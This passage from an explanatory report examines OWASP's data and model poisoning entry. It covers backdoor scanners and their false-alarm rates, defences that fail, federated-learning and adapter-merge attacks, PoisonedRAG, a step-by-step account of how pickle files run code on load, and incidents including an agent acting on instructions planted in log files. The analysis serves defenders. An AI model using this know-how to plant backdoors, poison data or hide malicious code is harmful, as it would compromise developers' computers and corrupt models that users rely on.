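| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | The changes in the weights, and clean fine-tuned models | 50 of 50 models | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 |
| Probes | Activations on every request | AUROC above 99% | Depends on the chosen threshold |
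| BEAT, in the tests by Li and colleagues | Outputs only | 0–2% of triggered prompts | Set at 5% of clean prompts |

The false-alarm figures are the weakest part of this evidence. A scanner that raises no false alarms on 13 clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 20%. If one model in a thousand on a public site has a backdoor, a scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would flag about 50 of them for each poisoned one, even if it caught every poisoned model. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), an early version of the scanner labelled clean models suspicious, and its search for harmful content was also triggered by an innocent tutorial on base64, a common way of encoding data as text. Larger models are another gap, since Microsoft tested its scanner only on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

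### Defences that fail against other attacks

Li and colleagues sorted attacks and defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. They found that defences built for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another, and BEAT's poor results are part of that pattern.

Three methods that harden a model before fine-tuning failed most clearly. Li and colleagues applied each method to three models, then planted a backdoor with three trigger words in the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers. Across the 27 combinations of method, model and trigger word, the backdoor's success rate was 100% in 24 and 98% in the other three. This test is severe because the attacker could retrain the model after the defender had finished, but anyone who publishes a modified copy of an open model can do the same.

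Antidote, a method that removes weights associated with harmful output, cut a backdoor's success rate from 84% to 44% on one model but raised it from 64% to 98% on another. The second model's compliance with harmful requests that had no trigger also rose, from 4% to 88%. That model had never had safety training, and Li and colleagues think Antidote removed weights the model needed for normal behaviour. Safe LoRA, a gentler method, weakened the same kind of backdoor in four of five models, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

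BEAT's failure has less to do with phases. One of its two tests used the kind of backdoor it was designed for, which disables refusals. Two of the five models did not provide a fair test, because the backdoor barely worked in one and the other complied with harmful requests anyway. On the other three, BEAT caught at most one of 50 triggered prompts. The models in the main comparisons all had 1 to 4 billion parameters, whereas BEAT's original tests used models with 7 or 8 billion. A developer should therefore test a defence on the model it is meant to protect before relying on published rates.

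None of OWASP's ten items explains how to remove a backdoor once someone has found it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that one specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, made removal more effective without knowledge of the trigger. For most teams, the practical remedy is to recheck the data and then retrain or replace the model, as HackerDNA advises. The old dataset versions kept under item 6 make that much easier.

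### The problem with federated learning

Item 8 recommends federated learning as a way to reduce the effect of tampered data. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them. This offers some protection against accidents, because no single participant controls all the data and one with bad data contributes only a small share of the average.

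Federated learning offers little protection against a deliberate attacker. If the server averages the changes from 100 equal participants, an attacker who multiplies their changes by 100 can move the shared model as far as if they had trained it alone. Researchers have planted backdoors in federated models this way. The participants' data also never reaches the server, so its operator cannot inspect the data or compare versions of it, which makes items 1, 2 and 6 much less useful.

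A server can limit the size of each participant's changes, or take the median of the changes instead of the average. An attacker can respond by staying under the limit and spreading the backdoor over many rounds, and the limits also reduce the influence of honest participants whose data is unusual. Any robustness comes from these limits rather than from federated learning. OWASP's 2023 text gave better advice because it recommended "federated learning and constraints to minimize the effect of outliers". The 2025 edition kept federated learning but dropped the constraints. A team that followed the shorter advice literally could let more parties into its training process and end up less safe.

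### Keeping data out of the weights

The remaining three items limit what a model learns permanently. Item 4 recommends separate models for different uses, each fine-tuned on its own dataset. Poison in one dataset then affects only one model, and people can check a small dataset more thoroughly. But if the models share a base model that has a backdoor, they may all inherit the backdoor.

Many teams make such variants with adapters, small sets of extra weights that they attach to an existing model. Li and colleagues tested an attack that merges a malicious adapter with a useful one, without any further training. One model refused 98–99% of the harmful test prompts before the merge and 9–10% after it, while its accuracy on an ordinary task changed by about a percentage point. A user who judged the adapter by its performance on that task would not notice the change. *LoRAScan* addresses this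 threat by looking for spikes in an adapter's activations as each prompt comes in, so the defender needs access to the adapter's internals.

Item 7 recommends storing user-supplied information as embeddings in a vector database instead of training the model on it, so that a team can delete false statements without retraining. But if all users share the database, one user's false statement can reach the others, so user-supplied text needs separate storage or a review before others can retrieve it. Sharing a database also creates a privacy risk because, according to HackerDNA, similarity searches often run across the whole index before the application checks what the user is allowed to see.

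Item 10 recommends RAG to reduce hallucinations, which are a different problem from poisoning because models make these false statements without any attacker. A correct retrieved document might override a false fact in a poisoned model's weights, but there is no reason to expect it to disable a backdoor. RAG also creates a new route for attack. Check Point, a security vendor, points out that attackers can use split-view and frontrunning techniques against the sources a RAG system draws on.

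PoisonedRAG is an attack on RAG systems. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes documents with two parts. One part resembles the question closely enough for the search to retrieve the document, and the other persuades the model to give the false answer. The model reads only the few passages that the search returns, so the attacker only has to outrank the genuine passages on that question, and the rest of the database hardly matters. A company's knowledge base may hold a million documents but only two about a particular refund rule, and a handful of false ones could crowd those two out. The data controls in items 1, 2 and 6 are therefore as useful for a RAG store as for a training set, although OWASP does not say so in item 10.

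### The missing advice on model files

The entry warns about malicious pickling, but none of the ten items mentions safe file formats, file scanning or signing, which are the usual defences.

The 2025 Supply Chain entry partly fills this gap. In it, OWASP recommends that developers use models only from verifiable sources, check them with signatures and file hashes, and keep a signed inventory of components. SC Media reports that OWASP also advises scanning adapters for anomalies and getting them from registries that enforce signing. But OWASP doesn't name a safe format in this entry's mitigations either.

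That omission matters because scanners often miss malicious pickle files. tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that, through 2025, security firms disclosed seven ways to bypass the scanner PickleScan. Slides in Canonical's *OOSC4 AI Odyssey* report that an attack from July 2026 had a 63% evasion rate across ten scanners. Both sources conclude that developers should stop using formats that can run code. The main alternative is safetensors, which stores a model's weights as plain data.

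A safe file format such as safetensors protects the computer that loads the model, but the weights inside can still be poisoned. A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, which helps only if the user checks the publisher's name. PoisonGPT's creators could have added a valid signature to their model under the lookalike name "EleuterAI".

OWASP goes further in the 2026 edition, but under Supply Chain rather than poisoning. According to HackerDNA, it says there that safer formats reduce the risk without eliminating it. Its example is ONNX, a format that stores a model's sequence of calculations along with its weights. An attacker can hide a backdoor in those calculations.

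## What incidents show and how practitioners use the entry

Attackers have repeatedly hidden malware in the files of published models. Clear cases of an attacker changing what a model learned are much rarer, and the most famous one is older than LLMs.

### Tay and other early cases

OWASP cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned partly from its conversations, and a group of users sent it racist and abusive messages until it posted similar ones itself. Microsoft took it offline within a day and apologised. The case fits OWASP's definition well because strangers could add to the data Tay learned from and nobody checked it first. It is weaker evidence about today's LLMs. Some of Tay's worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user told it to, which required no learning. Unlike Tay, most LLMs don't learn while talking to users.

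Gmail's spam filter is a less ambiguous example, though it isn't an LLM either. According to Vectra AI, attackers made at least four large-scale attempts to skew it between November 2017 and early 2018. They reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, so that the filter would learn to let similar messages through.

OWASP also cites a February 2024 JFrog report on about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. One of them opened a connection that gave a stranger control of any computer that loaded it. JFrog considered only about ten of the models dangerous, since most of the others looked like harmless experiments. According to Vectra AI, JFrog's count had reached 495 by May 2026. The two counts may use different definitions, so they don't prove that the problem grew fivefold.

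### How a pickle file runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. Most of the instructions are harmless, such as creating a list or putting a number in it. But Python can't rebuild every object from plain values, so the format also has an instruction that calls a function. An attacker can use it as follows:

1. The attacker writes a Python class with a method called `__reduce__`, which tells pickle how to rebuild objects of that class. The method names a function that runs system commands and supplies a command for it to run.
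2. The attacker saves an object of this class in the same file as a working model. Pickle writes the function's name and the command into the file.
3. A developer downloads the file and loads it. Python follows the instructions in order, finds the function and calls it with the attacker's command.
4. The command runs with the developer's permissions and can copy passwords or install malware. Python then finishes loading the model, which works as usual.

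All this happens before anyone asks the model a question. The weights can be identical to those of a clean model, in which case testing the model's answers would reveal nothing. Retraining, the usual remedy for poisoning, would not help because the attacker may already have the passwords, so the developer has to treat the computer as compromised. Code that runs during loading can also change the weights in memory, so the same file can be used to attack both the computer and the model.

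### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The biggest recent attack relied on a loader, a program that users ran to set up the model, rather than on pickle. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer reported that the repository containing the loader had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. According to Vectra AI, the loader fetched malware that stole browser passwords from Windows computers. The download figure is not a count of victims, because the malware targeted only Windows. Storing the weights in a safe format would not have protected anyone who ran the loader.

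Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, when a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the company's data processing and ran code on one of its machines. Unlike data poisoning, the attack didn't require anyone to train a model on the data. Attackers are also starting to target AI agents. In the same report where it counted 495 malicious models, JFrog found 969 malicious "skills", which are add-on packages for agents.

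Researchers' demonstrations cover more of what OWASP means by poisoning. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, researchers planted text in log files that an AI agent later read while sorting security alerts, and the agent acted on it. They reported a 90% success rate against one coding agent. MITRE ATLAS uses a maturity rating to separate real attacks from demonstrations. "Realized" means an attacker has used the technique in a real incident, "Demonstrated" means researchers have shown it on a realistic system, and "Feasible" means it has worked only in research. The table gives the ratings from the July 2026 release, as Vectra AI lists them, and the number of defences ATLAS links to each technique.

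| Technique | Maturity | Linked defences |
|---|---|---|
| Training data poisoning | Realized | 7 |
| Publishing poisoned models | Realized | 2 |
| Publishing poisoned datasets | Demonstrated | 1 |
| Poisoning a model directly | Demonstrated | 6 |
| RAG poisoning | Demonstrated | 2 |
| Poisoning an agent's context | Demonstrated | 2 |
| Poisoning the data in an agent's tools | Feasible | 1 |
| Poisoning an agent's tools | Realized | 0 |

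ATLAS covers all machine learning, so an attack like the one on Tay is enough for training data poisoning to be rated "Realized". The rating doesn't mean that anyone has poisoned an LLM's pre-training data to plant a backdoor. The technique in the last row is more worrying, because attackers already use it and ATLAS links no defence to it.

### Poisoning in the 2026 ranking

For the 2026 edition, OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the project built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 of which had enough detail. The community vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. OWASP's leaders gave the incidents less weight because they did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgment of hundreds of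 practitioners.

OWASP's announcement and the accounts by ReversingLabs and Invicti do not give poisoning's separate ranks in the vote and the incident data. Readers cannot work them out from the final ranking either, because OWASP appears to have used something other than a weighted average of the two ranks, perhaps one based on scores. Prompt Injection came first in the vote and outside the top ten in the incident data, so its weighted average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the data agreed fully on Sensitive Information Disclosure. If it came second in both, its average would be 2, which would put it ahead of Prompt Injection, yet Prompt Injection stayed first.

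Poisoning fell to fifth place because Excessive Agency climbed, so the fall is weak evidence that practitioners worry less about poisoning. Invicti names Prompt Injection and Misinformation as the two entries on which the vote and the data differed sharply, so the gap for poisoning was probably smaller. Another security vendor, Mend.io (2026), argues in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that voters focus on attacks such as injection and poisoning, while the most expensive failures involve no attacker. It bases this argument on the result for Misinformation and gives no figures for poisoning.

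### What a low count could mean

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) count poisoning separately in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*. They took GitHub security advisories, which are public notices of software flaws, from January 2025 to January 2026. They chose 100 at random from the 260 that concerned packages used with LLMs and labelled them with OWASP's 2025 categories. Poisoning applied to seven and Supply Chain to 44. Projects publish advisories whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw, so the seven are not evidence of seven attacks.

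Even this low figure depends on how Shifat and colleagues separated the two categories. Nine of the advisories involved unsafe deserialization, the type of flaw that pickle attacks exploit. The researchers labeled five of these Supply Chain and four poisoning. If they had labeled all nine Supply Chain, only three poisoning advisories would have remained.

OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP argues teams defend so heavily against prompt injection that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This argument is harder to apply to poisoning, because few teams can test a model for backdoors and so they are unlikely to be stopping many.

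A low count of poisoning incidents could mean that nobody notices the attacks. In a simulated attack described in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, researchers replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. According to Vectra AI, models with 1.3 billion parameters then gave 7.2% more harmful answers, but poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests. A hospital using such a model might see an occasional bad answer and attribute it to ordinary error. OWASP's classifiers would probably file that incident under Misinformation.

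Attacks that nobody notices don't get reported, so a lack of reported incidents doesn't prove that poisoning is rare. Still, rarity is probably a large part of the explanation for now. Carlini and colleagues looked for past split-view attacks and found none, which suggests that such attacks were at least uncommon by 2023. Criminals can also more easily put malware in a model's files, where it can steal passwords as soon as someone loads the model. An attacker who uses a backdoor has to wait for a victim to deploy the model and then get the trigger into its input. Scanning the most popular public models for old backdoors would be a better test of how rare poisoning is than waiting for incident reports.

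Vectra AI checked the main industry surveys, including Stanford's 2026 AI Index and the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity outlook, and found no figure for how often poisoning happens.

These uncertainties also make the incident data a weaker check on the vote. OWASP moved Misinformation up the ranking because of its high incident count, but took Prompt Injection's low count as a sign of good defences. If it explained every low count that way, incident data could move a risk up the ranking but never down.

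### How security teams use the entry

In threat modelling, a team works out in advance who could harm a system and how. Respan suggests going through all ten entries and naming the feature that makes each risk possible. For poisoning, this means listing every place where data or model files enter the system and everyone who can write there. ATLAS records a 2023 exercise in which researchers found more than 8,000 private container registries (servers that store packaged software) exposed to the internet by mistake. About 70% let outsiders write to them, and the registries held more than 1,000 AI models.

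Vectra AI, which sells tools for detecting intrusions, argues that monitoring this write access is the most useful thing a security team can do. An attacker who wants to poison a company's own data usually needs a stolen password or an exposed server first, and security teams already watch for both. This monitoring doesn't help with poisoned data that a company collects from the public web.

Red-team tools label their findings with OWASP's identifiers. Respan's tool, for example, attaches OWASP and ATLAS identifiers to each successful attack. This suits prompt injection, which a tester can try in a conversation, but Respan warns that testing for poisoning requires access to the build pipeline, the store of approved models and the points where data enters. It advises teams to report anything they couldn't reach as untested.

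Buyers also use the list in supplier questionnaires, and firms use it to assess themselves. AI Posture Check's *LLM04 · OWASP LLM Top 10* links five of the 30 questions in a self-assessment to this entry. Its recommended controls include adversarial testing for backdoors and reviewing the content of RAG stores. A score based on a firm's own answers shows only what the firm believes about its controls, so an auditor would still have to ask for proof. Questionnaires need to name the edition, because "LLM04" meant poisoning in 2025 and means Supply Chain in 2026.

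Practitioners also use the entry to classify incidents. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, labels each case with identifiers from the 2025 OWASP list, ATLAS and a NIST framework. OWASP also labels incidents in its own reports. Its report for early 2026 covers eight, according to the news site Claw Times, including a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used Anthropic's Claude to automate parts of their work. Such collections can't serve as a count of poisoning because they include cases like this one, in which the attackers used the model as a tool.

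### Mapping the entry to other frameworks

Companies that already follow another security framework need to know where poisoning fits in it. According to Invicti's list, OWASP's 2026 appendix covers nine frameworks, including ATLAS and the AI Controls Matrix, which comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body.

ATLAS is the most useful of these for describing an attack, because it has separate identifiers for poisoning training data, a model or a RAG store. OWASP's appendix lists only broad tactics, so a team has to choose the specific technique. It also has to record the ATLAS version, because identifiers change. On July 31, 2026, ATLAS merged its separate techniques for publishing poisoned datasets, models and agent tools into one, AML.T0115, so an audit from early 2026 may cite retired identifiers.

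The nine do not include NIST AI 100-2, the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The appendix instead uses NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which OWASP's 2025 entry also linked to, and its companion for generative AI. Those two documents deal with how an organisation manages risk, while the taxonomy classifies attacks. Its main categories include poisoning, evasion (fooling a finished model) and attacks on privacy. Its part on generative AI places data and model poisoning under supply-chain attacks, which avoids OWASP's problem of deciding which of two entries a corrupted download belongs to.

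The CSA's matrix lists 243 controls in 18 areas so that an organisation can check whether it has each one. A team might use OWASP's entry to identify the risk, ATLAS to describe the attack and the CSA's matrix to decide what an auditor should look at.

### An awareness list used as a standard

AI Era's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a reference page on the list, criticises OWASP for describing risks without setting a baseline of controls. An organisation can't derive a test plan directly from the list, which also has no instructions for responding to an incident. The criticism is fair for LLM04:2025. An auditor can't pass or fail an organisation on the entry's advice to "vet data vendors rigorously", but could do so on a requirement that every model file in use must match a hash recorded from its publisher.

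OWASP's GenAI Security Project aims to provide free guidance for understanding and reducing risks, according to its home page, *Identifying and tackling the risks of Gen AI systems and applications*, and OWASP never promised an audit standard. It publishes test methods separately, in the AI Testing Guide and the GenAI Red Teaming Guide. It likewise keeps its Top 10 for web applications separate from a much longer list of controls to verify. Much of the fault therefore lies with auditors and buyers who treat the LLM Top 10 as a checklist. But OWASP also advertises the 2026 edition as offering "actionable mitigations", and readers may reasonably expect a way to check them.

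### A worked example

Suppose a furniture retailer wants a model to draft replies to customers. It downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on 40,000 past support tickets and adds RAG so that the model can look up the current return rules. A competitor builds the same service on a hosted model, reached through the provider's interface, with RAG but no fine-tuning.

| Step | Retailer with the open-weight model | Competitor with the hosted model |
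|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Check the publisher's exact name, the signature and the file hashes | Ask the provider how it checks its training data |
| Loading it | Read any loader script first, use a safe file format and an isolated computer, then scan the weights for backdoors | No model file to load and no access to the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Keep a dated copy of the tickets, limit how many come from one customer, and compare the model's answers before and after | No fine-tuning data to check |
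| Adding RAG | Restrict and log edits, and check which passages the search returns for common questions | The same checks |
| Running the service | Require staff approval for refunds, and repeat the tests after every change | The same checks, with a fixed model version if the provider offers one |

The retailer can examine the weights but probably not the pre-training data, because most developers of open-weight models don't publish it. If someone poisoned that data, the retailer's best chance of finding out is the backdoor scan, though current scanners have limits.

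The tickets are easier to check. An attacker can pose as a customer and write the customer's half of a training example. But the retailer's staff write the replies that the model learns to imitate, so an outside attacker would also have to get them to send replies that serve the attack. Wan and colleagues planted an association with about 100 examples. If the retailer uses at most five tickets per customer, an attacker who needed 100 would have to open 20 accounts, and 20 new customers with oddly similar complaints are easier to spot than one.

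Both companies have a RAG store, which needs the strictest controls. Vectra AI reports that in the PoisonedRAG experiments, five malicious texts per question achieved a 90% success rate in a database of millions of texts. Both companies should let only a few employees edit the return rules and keep customer-written text in a separate store. These controls have to continue after launch. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* points out that training data usually exists only during development, whereas an application retrieves documents while it is running.

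The competitor avoids the risk of malicious model files because the provider loads the model on its own computers. But the competitor has to trust the provider about everything that happened to the model before it reached the interface. If a customer asks in a questionnaire whether the competitor has tested the model for poisoning, the accurate answer is that it has tested its own documents and the model's ordinary behaviour, but not the model's training.
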